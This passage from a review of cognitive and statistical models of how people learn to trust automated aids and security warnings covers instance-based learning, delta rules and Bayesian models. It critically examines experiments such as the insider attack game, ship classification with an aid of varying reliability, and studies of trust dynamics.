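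The memory model would predict the same result for a rating given straight after the last image, although the result looks like evidence against it. With a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, a mistake on the last image would get about 16% of the weight in the estimate of reliability, and a mistake on the first image about 4%. Also, unlike in COBALT, an early mistake couldn't lead participants to avoid the classifier and miss its later successes, because they saw every classification whatever they thought of it.

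People's trust ratings and their use of an aid can also change independently. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's tendency to switch to the aid's answer rose or fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change detectably. A test of the COBALT predictions would therefore need to record people's choices throughout, as well as their trust ratings.

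### Changing the display

An attacker or a designer could also add or remove cues. In one set of simulations, the model started with one cue and later had both. Its experiences with one cue still influenced its choices, so it chose the automation on almost 60% of the trials where the automation was going to fail, compared with about half when it had both cues from the start.

In the reverse order, the model began with both cues and then lost one. When only age remained, its use of the automation rose from 72% to 85%, and negative predictive power rose from about 47% to 65%. When only number remained, use rose from 67% to 82%, and negative predictive power rose from about 49% to 74%. Lebiere and colleagues interpret this as a lasting benefit of training with more information.

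However, those figures imply that the model became worse at avoiding failures. With age alone, it called the commander on about 33% of the trials where the automation would fail, down from 45%. With number alone, the figure fell from 53% to about 44%. Negative predictive power improved because unnecessary calls fell even more. That trade-off is reasonable when a failure causes a delay of a few seconds, but it could be a bad one for a security team if a failure meant missing an attack.

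Lebiere and colleagues also ran longer simulations, in which the model spent three blocks with the second display. After moving from one cue to two, its negative predictive power reached 93%, compared with 81% in the baseline. But the baseline lasted only one block, so the improvement may have come from extra practice. To separate the effect of practice from that of changing cues, they would need to compare this model with one that had used both cues for the same total number of trials.

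### How far the results extend

The model uses ACT-R's default values for decay, noise and the mismatch penalty. This makes its match with human averages more impressive than one obtained by adjusting those values, as was done for the intrusion-detection game. However, the researchers developed the model with these human data and chose its starting instances by hand, so the match was not a prediction made in advance.

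The data are also limited. The experiment comes from *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* (Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, 2019), which presented one participant's results to demonstrate a measure of workload. With 16 participants, each average rating has a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points. Many other models could therefore match the ratings equally well.

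COBALT's feedback was also unusually clear, because a wrong arrow visibly disappeared and the search always ended at the target. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022) proposed a very similar model for train dispatchers who receive automated advice about danger signals, but they had not yet tested it on dispatchers.

When Blaha presented the model at a conference in 2020, Marieke van Vugt asked in the online discussion whether it could explain individual differences, such as why some people rely on automation more than others. The published results don't show whether it can. All simulated participants have the same parameters and starting instances, so they differ only through random noise and the experiences that follow. In three of the four conditions, the simulated participants' reliability estimates varied only about half as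 much as people's ratings.

People can differ greatly in how they learn what a display means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed people an AI whose confidence was highest when it was most likely to be wrong. After 30 trials of feedback, 44% of them were still little better than chance at judging whether its answers were right, while the rest had learned to use the reversed signal.

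## Predicting how one person responds to warnings

To predict one person's next decision, a model has to take in that person's experiences as they happen. The COBALT simulations did not follow particular people, but Cranford and colleagues tried to do so with the insider attack game, in which players receive warnings that are sometimes false and decide whether to heed them.

Each player takes the role of an employee trying to steal data from the company's computers, and receives warnings that a security analyst is watching. The game therefore shows how people learn about unreliable warnings, not how analysts behave. Its warnings come from an opponent who is trying to deceive the player, whereas an intrusion detection system raises false alarms by accident. Players also find out whether a warning was true only by ignoring it, while an analyst usually has to investigate to find out.

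### The insider attack game

On each trial, the player sees six computers, each with a reward, a penalty and the probability that someone is monitoring it. Two analysts, controlled by an algorithm, monitor one computer each. The player selects a computer, may see a warning that an analyst is monitoring it, and then continues or withdraws. Continuing earns the reward, or incurs the penalty if an analyst is monitoring the computer. Withdrawing earns nothing. After a short practice, the 100 participants played four rounds of 25 trials, with new computers in each round.

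The algorithm always sends a warning when an analyst is watching. It also sends false warnings, at a rate that makes continuing after a warning worth exactly zero on average:

False warning rate = (penalty × m) / (reward × (1 − m))

Here m is the probability that an analyst is watching. One computer in the first round had a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 51% chance of being watched, so the false warning rate was about 65%. In 100 visits, a player would see 51 true warnings and about 32 false ones. A player who continued after every warning would lose 255 points on the true ones and gain 255 on the false ones.

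Across the whole game, warnings appear on about two thirds of trials, and half of them are false. According to the game theory behind the algorithm, a perfectly rational player withdraws after every warning and so continues on only 33% of trials. People continued on about 79% of trials.

Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with 98 players. Even after a warning, players continued more than 70% of the time, about equally often whether the warning was true or false. Almost half the players continued on more than 95% of all trials.

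The gap between 33% and 79% is large, but it did not reduce players' average earnings. Continuing after a warning has an expected value of zero, so players who ignore every warning earn as much on average as players who heed every one. The 33% prediction depends on the assumption that players settle ties in the defender's favour.

The warnings did have some effect, because players who never saw any continued on 98.4% of trials. A third group saw each warning with the percentage of the time that the warning for that computer was false. They continued on 81.1% of trials, not significantly different from the 79.4% in the group that saw warnings without the percentage. This is only weak evidence that people ignore such percentages, because the ones shown gave players no reason to prefer withdrawing.

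### Stored expectations and confirmation bias

The memory model predicts that the person will continue if its blended value for continuing is above zero. It uses only the presence or absence of a warning, not the details of the computer.

The model stores expectations as well as outcomes because the original theory of instance-based learning holds that people remember both. The next table shows the effect on a player who won 6 points by ignoring a first warning and lost 8 by ignoring a second. For simplicity, all memories have equal weight.

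| | Outcomes only | Outcomes and expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation at the second warning | +6 | +6 |
| Memory after the second warning | 6, −8 | 6, 6, −8 |
| Expectation at the third warning | −1 | +1.3 |
| Choice at the third warning | Withdraw | Continue |

The player with stored expectations carries on after a loss because the earlier expectation of winning 6 points counts like another win. Cranford and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

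The bias can also keep a player withdrawing. If the player loses another 8 points at the third warning, their expectation falls to about −0.5 and they withdraw at the fourth. Each withdrawal then adds another negative expectation to memory but no new outcome, so the player may never discover that later warnings are false.

The 2020 article reports that the model's overall rate of continuing without stored expectations is about 49%. The 2021 article gives a rate of nearly 50% for trials with a warning, compared with almost 75% for people. These figures can't be the same measure, because a model that continued after half the warnings and on nearly all trials without one would have an overall rate of about 67%. By either figure, leaving out expectations lowers the rate by at least 25 percentage points.

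This doesn't show that people store expectations. In the table, the stored expectation equals the current average, so adding it leaves the average unchanged and only reduces the weight of the next outcome from a half to a third. A model that simply learned more slowly might behave much the same way, especially as this model starts with a memory of winning 5 points after a warning. Asking players before each decision what they expect would test this more directly.

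The spread among simulated players also resembled the spread among real ones, but that doesn't tell us which simulated player corresponds to which person.

### Following one player

A simulated player and a real one who start the game together soon have different experiences by chance, and the simulation then predicts that person's behavior poorly. Cranford and colleagues correct the model after every trial, using two methods from computer tutoring. Model-tracing corrects the model's record of what happened, and knowledge-tracing corrects its record of what the person expected.

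Suppose a player selects a computer with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 5, and a warning appears.

1. The model blends its memories of earlier warnings and arrives at an expected value of, say, +1.2. It predicts that the player will continue.
2. The player withdraws, so the prediction was wrong.
3. Model-tracing replaces the model's decision and outcome with the player's. Memory now contains a withdrawal worth 0.
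4. Knowledge-tracing infers from the withdrawal that the player expected a loss. It replaces the expectation of +1.2 with the full penalty, −5.
5. The model uses the corrected memory to predict the next decision.

If the player had continued when the model predicted a loss, knowledge-tracing would have stored the full reward of +8. When the model's choice matches the player's, the model's prediction stays the same.

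The fourth step involves a lot of guesswork, because a withdrawal suggests only that the player expected less than zero, and −5 is the worst possible outcome. If the model's +1.2 was the average of four equally weighted memories, adding −5 lowers it to −0.04, so a single disagreement reverses the prediction. The model could therefore learn to copy a person's recent choices even if its account of their reasons was wrong. Cranford and colleagues report results only for the two methods together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

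The table shows how often the traced model's prediction agreed with the player's decision.

| Round | Mean agreement | Standard deviation between players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 12.3 points |
| 2 | 90.8% | 11.4 points |
| 3 | 89.6% | 12.4 points |
| 4 | 86.8% | 15.5 points |

Agreement between the model's predictions and players' decisions rose in the second round, but by the fourth it was back to about where it started, and the differences between players were largest. For some players, agreement was not far above 60%. Cranford and colleagues nonetheless conclude that predictions improve as the model gets more data on a person's decisions.

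Agreement was 83.3% on the first trial, when the model had no data on the individual. It averaged 88.4% over the four rounds, so tracking each person's decisions may have added only about 5 percentage points.

### What simple rules would score

People continued on 79% of trials, so always predicting "continue" would be right 79% of the time. Cranford and colleagues don't compare the traced model with this or any other simple rule.

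The next table shows how four rules would do with three imaginary players. All three continue whenever there is no warning, and warnings appear at random on two thirds of trials.

| Prediction | Player ignores every warning | Player heeds every warning | Player ignores half the warnings at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "continue" | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Same choice as last time | 100% | 56% | 56% |
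| Player's usual choice | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Player's usual choice for that message | 100% | 100% | 67% |

For the real players, we can estimate some of these scores from the published average of 79.4% and standard deviation of 24.7 points. Predicting each person's usual choice would be right at least 79% of the time. Its highest possible score is:

0.5 + √(0.247² + 0.294²) ≈ 0.88

The 0.294 is the distance between the average rate and one half. The rule would reach 88% only if everyone were equally consistent. People's consistency varied, so the traced model probably did somewhat better. Predicting that each person will repeat their last choice would score about 79% if that person's successive choices were unrelated, and more if they came in streaks.

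The last rule in the table is a stronger baseline because, like the model, it takes the warning into account. The published averages aren't enough to calculate its score. If it also reached 88%, the model's memory for outcomes would add nothing to a simple record of what each person does after a warning and without one.

Cranford and colleagues also report that each player's overall rate of continuing closely matched that of the model tracing them (r² = 0.95). But predicting that each player will repeat their last choice would match those rates almost perfectly, because it reproduces the player's choices one trial late.

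Baselines would matter even more in an alert queue. In the earlier base-rate example, a rule that always predicted "dismiss" would agree with a perfect analyst 91% of the time.

In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024) compared a traced model with simple rules for predicting players' choices. Players searched a building for victims in Minecraft and could either treat victims as they found them or give priority to critical ones, who would die halfway through. The model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 100% after 20 to 25 decisions. Predicting the player's most frequent choice so far did nearly as well at first but improved much less. Predicting that the player would repeat the previous choice did clearly worse and didn't improve.

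The model's starting accuracy of 85% was inflated. If a room contained only critical victims, the two strategies were indistinguishable, so any prediction counted as correct. The researchers had also given the model an initial preference for critical victims, which the players happened to share. When they removed both advantages, the model began at chance and still reached the same final accuracy. This is better evidence than the insider attack game results that the model learned about individuals.

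However, only the model had data on how many victims of each kind were in the room. A fairer comparison would have been with a rule that predicted the player's usual choice in similar rooms. Unlike the insider attack model, this model did not store expectations, so the evidence for tracing doesn't depend on that feature.

### Players who ignored the warnings

Cranford and colleagues wanted to predict individual decisions so they could choose the best message for each player. If an analyst was watching, the system would send whichever message made the player more likely to continue and be caught. If nobody was watching, it would send the one that made the player more likely to withdraw. In simulations, the rate of continuing was on average only 2.7% lower than among people under the original scheme.

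Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, tried a simpler personalised scheme on 99 people. It switched between blocks of ten trials with some false warnings and blocks in which every warning was true, to rebuild the player's belief in the warnings when necessary. To decide when to switch, it estimated how likely the player was to continue after a warning:

Estimate = recent decisions to continue / (recent decisions to continue + recent withdrawals)

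Each decision has the weight t^(−0.5), where t is the time since it happened. If a player continued one step ago and withdrew four steps ago, the estimated chance that they continue is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. This estimate does not depend on the outcomes of those decisions, so it is close to predicting the person's usual choice, with extra weight on recent decisions. The scheme used wins and losses only to estimate how much a truthful block would change the player's behaviour.

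People continued more often than the memory model had predicted, and the scheme protected the computers only slightly better than the original scheme. About 44% of players continued on at least 95% of trials, even though the scheme gave them almost nothing but truthful blocks, in which continuing after a warning always loses points.

Confirmation bias doesn't easily explain these players, because it slows learning from losses but doesn't prevent it. In a survey afterwards, almost 23% of them said they had ignored the warnings, and about another 10% said they always attacked. Nobody in the rest of the sample said they had ignored the warnings. When Cranford and colleagues removed the warning from the model's memory, the model continued on 96% of trials, much like these players. Continuing every time still earned points overall, so ignoring the warnings was also a workable strategy.

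The original model predicted the other 56% of players well, but this is less impressive because the researchers had separated the two groups by the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. In the first experiment, almost half the players continued on more than 95% of trials. The model reproduced that group's behaviour through stored expectations, but many of them may simply have paid no attention to the warnings.

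An analyst who has stopped reading a detector's alerts would be slow to notice that the detector has improved. A traced model would not predict this delay if it assumed the analyst was still taking the alerts into account.

### Warnings that went missing

In another experiment, the model's predictions were wrong in the opposite direction. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues withheld 30% of the warnings that 101 players should have received and added warnings on 10% of the trials that should have had none. The researchers still told players in the instructions that they could trust the absence of a warning.

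This time, people continued less often than the model predicted. After a loss without a warning, players still continued when there was no warning but withdrew more often when there was one, even though such a loss would seem to be a reason to distrust silence. Misses thus increased compliance instead of reducing reliance in the narrow sense defined earlier. Perhaps players believed the instructions and assumed they had overlooked a warning.

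Cranford and colleagues revised the model to fit the new results. Simulated players now dwell on an unexpected loss and remember it as if a warning had been present, and 23% of them ignore warnings altogether, a figure based on the earlier survey. The revised model matched those results closely, but it did not predict them, because the researchers chose the changes after seeing the results and searched for the settings that fit best.

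Setting the proportion at 23% improves the average but doesn't identify who ignores the warnings. Cranford and colleagues suggest that a model could learn which cues matter to each person. In *Improving the Prediction of Individual Engagement in Recommendations using Cognitive Models*, Seow, Zhao and colleagues did something similar for 210 mothers in a health programme that sent weekly recorded messages. They built a separate traced model for each mother, with its own weights for how much she had listened the week before and how long ago staff had last phoned her.

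The models learned from 25 weeks of data and predicted how much each mother would listen over the next 14. Their average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for a neural network trained on the mothers' pooled records.

Better predictions didn't lead to better decisions, however. In a simulation of which mothers staff should phone, the network's choices kept 61% of mothers listening, compared with 56% for the memory models, which did no better than phoning mothers in turn. Seow and colleagues point out that another neural network of the same type generated the simulated responses, which may have favoured the network.

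### When the options change in value

Detectors improve after an update or get worse as attackers change their methods, so a useful model should predict how quickly a person will adjust. In *Adaptation to change in binary choice*, Ferreira and Gonzalez (2024) had people choose repeatedly between two options, one of which gradually became better or worse. The memory model adapted better than people did. A model that switches before the person does will mispredict the person's choices just when a change in behaviour matters most.

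People adapted better when an option was getting worse, but the model predicted their choices more accurately when an option was getting better. People may have missed improvements in options they rarely tried. If they mostly stuck with the familiar option, their choices would be easy to predict, and simply predicting that each person would repeat their last choice might also have done well. A test of tracing under changing conditions should therefore score the decisions around each switch separately.

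### Cognitive twins

Lebiere and colleagues argue that a traced memory model can become a "cognitive twin" of its user. They say it needs far less data than ordinary machine learning, can represent many kinds of people through their different experiences, and makes predictions that can be explained by the memories behind them. The twin might recommend decisions, step in when the user is about to make a poor one, or take over repetitive or dangerous work.

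A twin that faithfully copies an analyst would repeat the analyst's mistakes if it took over their queue, as would other systems that imitate analysts. If the twin is instead used to watch for mistakes, it has to predict them, but it also needs an independent way to recognise them.

Lebiere and colleagues also cite a 2024 follow-up by Cranford's team, *Personalized model-driven interventions for decisions from experience*, for the point that early experiences can have an outsized effect on later strategy, as they did in the COBALT simulations. An assistant that began tracing an analyst several months into the analyst's job would miss those early experiences.

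*Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) uses machine learning to derive a description of each person from behavioural experiment data, without specifying in advance how memory works. *CoAX* (2026) models how people use explanations of an AI's output. It still uses instance-based learning, but adds a separate extension for each reasoning strategy identified in an initial study. This approach would suit the insider attack game, where some players weighed up the warnings and others ignored them.

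Veksler and colleagues suggest tracing the users and defenders of a network to predict their biases, errors and negligence. An employer would need a detailed record of the alerts each analyst saw and how the analyst responded. Tracing employees would raise questions of privacy and consent that hardly arose in the game, where players had agreed to take part and could lose only a small bonus. Analysts might reasonably ask whether they can refuse, and whether a manager would see a prediction that they were about to be negligent.

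Cranford and colleagues discuss tracking mainly as a practical problem, because it is hard to link a series of attacks to one person. It is much easier to link decisions to a logged-in employee. The researchers designed their personalised warnings to exploit each player's biases, and an intruder who obtained an analyst's twin could similarly use it to work out which alerts that analyst was most likely to dismiss.

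## Rival models of how people learn an aid's reliability

People could learn how reliable a machine is without remembering individual cases, by keeping a single running estimate of how often it is right and adjusting that estimate after each success or failure. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared models of this kind with several memory-based models, using 240 people's judgements of an automated aid from three earlier experiments.

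### Three experiments with unannounced changes

The participants, all undergraduates, classified ships on a display. For each ship, they applied a set of rules to choose one of six types and rated their confidence. The aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. After the screen showed the correct answer and whether they and the aid had been right, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider reset to 50% before every judgement.

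| Experiment | Condition | How often the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 ships) | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% |
| 2 (160 ships) | Start-high | 95% and 55%, alternating every 40 ships |
| 2 | Start-low | 55% and 95%, alternating every 40 ships |
| 2 | Constant | 75% throughout |
| 3 (160 ships) | Large drop | 90%, except 30% for ships 41 to 80 |
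| 3 | Medium drop | 90%, except 50% for ships 41 to 80 |
| 3 | Small drop | 90%, except 70% for ships 41 to 80 |

Nobody warned participants about the changes. In the third experiment, the instructions said that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so participants could judge its reliability only from its record.

People's estimates of the aid's reliability lagged behind its true reliability and were strongly affected by the latest outcome. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which first reported the second and third experiments, also found that people who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the aid had become highly reliable again.

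### How each model updates its estimate

The Bayesian model assumes that the aid has one fixed level of reliability, which the person gradually works out:

Estimate = (p + successes) / (p + q + successes + failures)

Here p and q represent what the person believed beforehand, as if they had already seen p successes and q failures. The order of outcomes makes no difference to the estimate. In the large drop condition, the aid was right 36 times in the first 40 and 12 times in the next 40. After these 80 ships, someone with no prior belief would put its reliability at 60%, although it had been 30% for the last 40.

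The delta rule moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

If the estimated reliability is 0.80 and the learning rate is 0.1, a success raises the estimate to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.72. Old outcomes lose influence at a steady rate, so the model can track changes in the aid's reliability.

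The two-speed delta rule runs both a slow and a fast learner. It normally outputs the slow learner's estimate, but switches to the fast learner's when the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

In two of the models, a person judges an aid's reliability by sampling from memory. In one, the person recalls a single past outcome, most likely a recent one, and bases the whole judgement on it. In the other, the person uses either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes so far.

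The contingent sampling model assumes that people judge an aid by recalling earlier points at which the recent sequence of outcomes was the same. If the aid has just been right and then wrong, they would recall previous occasions when it was right and then wrong, and average what happened next.

The change-detection model keeps its estimate of the aid's reliability until the evidence against that estimate is strong enough. It then tests whether the aid changed at some earlier point and, if so, bases its estimate only on outcomes since then. It can also remove a change it added earlier. A baseline model assumes no learning, so its estimate never changes.

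### The two-speed rule step by step

In the high condition of the first experiment, the average fitted values were a starting estimate of 0.78, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.31. The table applies them to two failures followed by a success.

| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
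| Failure | 0.757 | 0.507 | 0.250 | 0.76 |
| Failure | 0.734 | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.33 |
| Success | 0.742 | 0.564 | 0.178 | 0.74 |

The first failure barely changes the stated estimate because the difference is still below the threshold. The second failure pushes the difference over the threshold, and the stated estimate falls to 0.33. A single success then brings the estimate back to 0.74. If the success had come between the two failures, the difference would have peaked at 0.299 and the stated estimate would never have fallen below 0.74.

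An ordinary delta rule can't explain both the effect of the latest outcome and longer-term learning. Strickland and colleagues found that it underestimated the first, and that raising its learning rate to correct this spoiled its account of the second.

The values in the example are averages, and they varied between conditions and between people. With the medium drop condition's average fast rate of 0.11 and threshold of 0.15, it would take three failures in a row to trigger the switch.

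### Fitting the models to each person

Strickland and colleagues fitted every model to each person separately by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that made that person's judgements most probable. They assumed that judgements scatter around the model's estimate in a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 100%. If the estimate is 76% and the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, a judgement of 70% is about 100 times as probable as one of 33%.

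A model with more parameters can fit better just by being more flexible. To allow for this, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower scores are better:

BIC = (number of parameters × ln(number of judgements)) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

With 160 judgements, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 5 points. The two-speed rule has two more parameters than the ordinary delta rule, so it has to fit a person's judgements better by enough to offset about 10 points.

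The next table adds up the published scores for all eight conditions. The last column covers only the 83% of participants for whom one model was clearly better than the rest. It gives each model's lowest and highest share of those participants across the conditions.

| Model | Total BIC above the two-speed rule | Share of clearly classified people |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 0 | 17–48% |
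| Delta rule | 2,414 | 5–22% |
| Latest outcome or overall average | 7,192 | 0–17% |
| Change detection | 7,256 | 4–37% |
| One remembered outcome | 7,608 | 0–26% |
| Bayesian | 11,326 | 0–9% |
| No learning | 12,455 | 4–47% |
| Contingent sampling | 31,973 | 0–4% |

The two-speed rule had the best total in seven of the eight conditions. In the start-low condition, the model that recalls one outcome did better only because one participant responded unusually. The ranking also held when Strickland and colleagues allowed for people systematically overstating or understating probabilities.

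Still, the two-speed rule was the best-fitting model for no more than 48% of the clearly classified people in any condition. People best fitted by the change-detection model hardly reacted to the latest outcome but adjusted over the longer term. Designers of a system that predicts one analyst's trust would therefore do better to fit several models to that analyst than to assume that the best model overall applies.

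### People who seemed not to learn

The no-learning model was the best description of 47% of clearly classified people in the small drop condition but only 4% in the large drop condition. (The article's text gives the lowest share as 7%, but its table shows 4%.) This makes sense because people in the small drop condition had little to learn. The instructions gave the aid's reliability as 90%, which was accurate except for 40 ships, when it was 70%. BIC also favours the no-learning model when someone's judgements change only slightly, because the delta rule needs an extra parameter to describe the change.

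The true share of people who didn't learn could be higher, since the researchers excluded 20 others who seemed disengaged, for example because they gave "50%" as their answer more than half the time.

Judgements can also stay the same while beliefs change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. Their reports didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

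On average, reports changed by about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. Among reports that did change, the figure was about 95%. Biswas and colleagues warn that the 95% figure doesn't show that people's underlying learning is nearly perfect, because it excludes every report that didn't change. An unchanged report also doesn't show that someone learned nothing, as they may have rounded their answer or thought the change too small to report. In the worked example, a success on the first trial would have raised the slow estimate by less than one percentage point.

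The slider's design also matters. In an earlier study that supported the change-detection model, the slider stayed at the person's last answer, so leaving it there took less effort than making a small adjustment. Resetting it to 50%, as in the ship experiments, removes that difference in effort but might pull judgements towards 50%.

### What the comparison means for instance models

Contingent sampling, a memory model, did worse than no learning in every condition. This is weaker evidence against instance-based learning (IBL) than it may seem, because the main reason for the failure was specific to these experiments. The number of correct recommendations in each block of 8 or 10 ships was fixed in advance, so a success slightly reduced the chance of another. For example, if the aid was right on 6 of 8 ships in random order, it would be right 71% of the time after a success in the same block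 (5 of the remaining 7) and 86% of the time after a failure (6 of 7).

Contingent sampling picks up this pattern, so it tends to predict higher estimates after a failure, whereas people gave lower ones. An IBL model would have the same problem if it used the recent sequence of outcomes as a cue, but the IBL models described earlier use features of the situation, such as an alert's severity or the age of the data.

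The poor results for recalling a single outcome are more relevant to models that retrieve one instance and copy it, as Dutt and colleagues' simulated defender does, than to models that use blending. Like blending, the delta rule gives a weighted average of past outcomes, and the single-outcome model becomes equivalent to the delta rule if the person recalls many outcomes and averages them. The delta rule's success is therefore compatible with people storing individual experiences.

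The two kinds of average differ in how quickly old outcomes lose weight. In an IBL model with a decay of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, an experience four steps old has half the weight of one a step old. A delta rule with a learning rate of about 0.21 gives the same ratio. But an experience 20 steps old has 22% of the weight of one a step old in the IBL model, and only about 1% under the delta rule. The IBL model can therefore respond to recent outcomes and still draw on a long record, which the ordinary delta rule did poorly.

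It also predicts that the latest outcome will matter less as people gain experience. With the same settings and no starting instances, that outcome gets about 9% of the total weight after 40 ships and 4% after 160, whereas under the delta rule it always gets 21%. Strickland and colleagues didn't fit a full IBL model with activation, cue similarity and blending, so we don't know how it would have ranked. They also couldn't have tested cue similarity with their data, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the ships.

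Delta rules can use cues as well. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, where people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, the model had two running values instead of one:

Log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of its stated confidence

After each answer, a delta rule adjusts both values, with separate learning rates for correct and wrong answers. The model matched 75% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. In the condition where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, people who learned the reversed signal had much higher learning rates for sensitivity than those who didn't.

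This model generalises differently from an IBL model. On average, people began with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, so they gave the AI an 89% chance of being right when it was 90% confident and a 29% chance when it was 10% confident. Suppose the AI is wrong when 90% confident, and the learning rates are 0.1. The person's estimate for 90% confidence falls to 83%, but the estimate for 10% confidence rises to 36%, because the person now gives less weight to the AI's confidence, whether high or low. In an IBL model, the remembered error would lower both estimates, though the one for 10% confidence only slightly. An experiment could distinguish the models by checking how people treat a low-confidence answer straight after a confident mistake.

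### Trust as a changing state

Engineers often model trust as a quantity that rises and falls over time. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a person's next level of trust in a robot as a linear function of the current level plus random noise, with different coefficients after a success and after a failure. Without the noise, the delta rule is a special case of this model. In the 2018 data, a failure reduced trust more when trust was high, as the delta rule predicts.

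Researchers often conclude from such results that failures affect trust more than successes do. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with 75 people who tried to recognise pictures, received a recommendation and then gave a final answer. When people were right both before and after the recommendation, their trust rose by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale if the recommendation was right and fell by 3.7 if it was wrong.

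A delta rule with one learning rate can make trust fall more after a failure than it rises after a success. If trust stands at 75 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the learning rate is 0.05, a success raises it by 1.25 points and a failure lowers it by 3.75, because 75 is further from 0 than from 100. A larger reaction to failures therefore does not by itself show that people give them extra weight.

An ordinary delta rule has more trouble explaining another finding. Among people whose first answer was right, a wrong recommendation reduced trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. An IBL model that stores the results of following and rejecting advice could explain the difference, because only the people who followed the advice experienced a bad result.

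Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, extended the Bayesian model so that successes and failures can carry different weights. With a constant reliability r, trust eventually settles at:

Trust = (r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With illustrative weights of 20 and 50, trust in a 90% reliable aid settles at 78%. In a test of the model, 39 people reported their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated drones. The model predicted their trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than that of earlier models.

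The Bayesian model may have done better here partly because the drones' reliability was constant for each person. That can't be the full explanation, because in the ship experiments the Bayesian model did worse than a model with no learning even when reliability was constant. Adding separate weights wouldn't make the Bayesian model sensitive to the order of outcomes. Guo and Yang's model learns about a person only from their trust ratings, which a busy analyst may not have time to give.

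### From judgement to action

These results don't show what people would do with an aid. Hutchinson and colleagues report that people accepted an aid's advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications. After a period of low reliability, how often people accepted the advice also diverged from how reliable they judged the aid to be, so a model that predicted their judgements perfectly could still predict their decisions wrongly.

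In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) modelled how people weigh advice against what they see. They used an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer has enough. With a 95% reliable aid, the advice added evidence for the recommended answer. With a 75% reliable aid, people mostly treated it as an adviser, and it affected their choices less. The researchers suggest that learned reliability could affect this process, so that advice adds more evidence as people's estimate of the aid's reliability rises.

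Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, connect trust to action through thresholds. Sixteen people drove a simulated car and could switch its automation on or off. The model updates trust, perceived risk and mental workload every second. For trust, the equation is:

Next trust = a × current trust + b × task complexity + c

Complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The model predicts that the automation will be on if trust or workload is above the driver's threshold, or if perceived risk is below it. The model has 12 parameters for each driver, fitted to that driver's ratings and use of the automation.

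The fitted model correctly predicted the state of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. But for three of those 13 it never predicted a switch, so it was only as accurate as assuming that the driver would leave the automation as it was.

Jeevanandam and Jain then refitted the model to the first half of each drive for the seven drivers it had fitted well, and tested it on the second half. Its accuracy averaged 71%, with four drivers above 80% and two below 50%. For one driver, it predicted all three takeovers. The automation never made a mistake during the study, so the results can't show how drivers learn from its errors.

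All of these models treat a person's own skill as fixed, but relying on a machine could change it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which people delegate more when the AI outperforms them and lose skill when they don't practise. Its two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. With the default settings, someone exactly as skilled as the AI ends up delegating everything if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and nothing if they start with less. Huang and Vishnoi haven't calibrated the model to human data, so that tipping point is only an illustration. But if analysts lose skill in this way, a record of the detector's successes and failures won't be enough to predict how much they rely on it.

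## Experiments on following wrong machine advice

Anyone who follows a good aid will sometimes make a mistake they would have avoided alone. Suppose a person is right in 80 of 100 cases, an aid is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. If the person always accepts the aid's answer, they lose 8 correct answers and gain 18. The 8 lost answers look like automation bias, even though the person gets 10 more cases right overall. To tell bias from sensible use, an experiment has to establish what people would have decided alone and how accurate the aid was.

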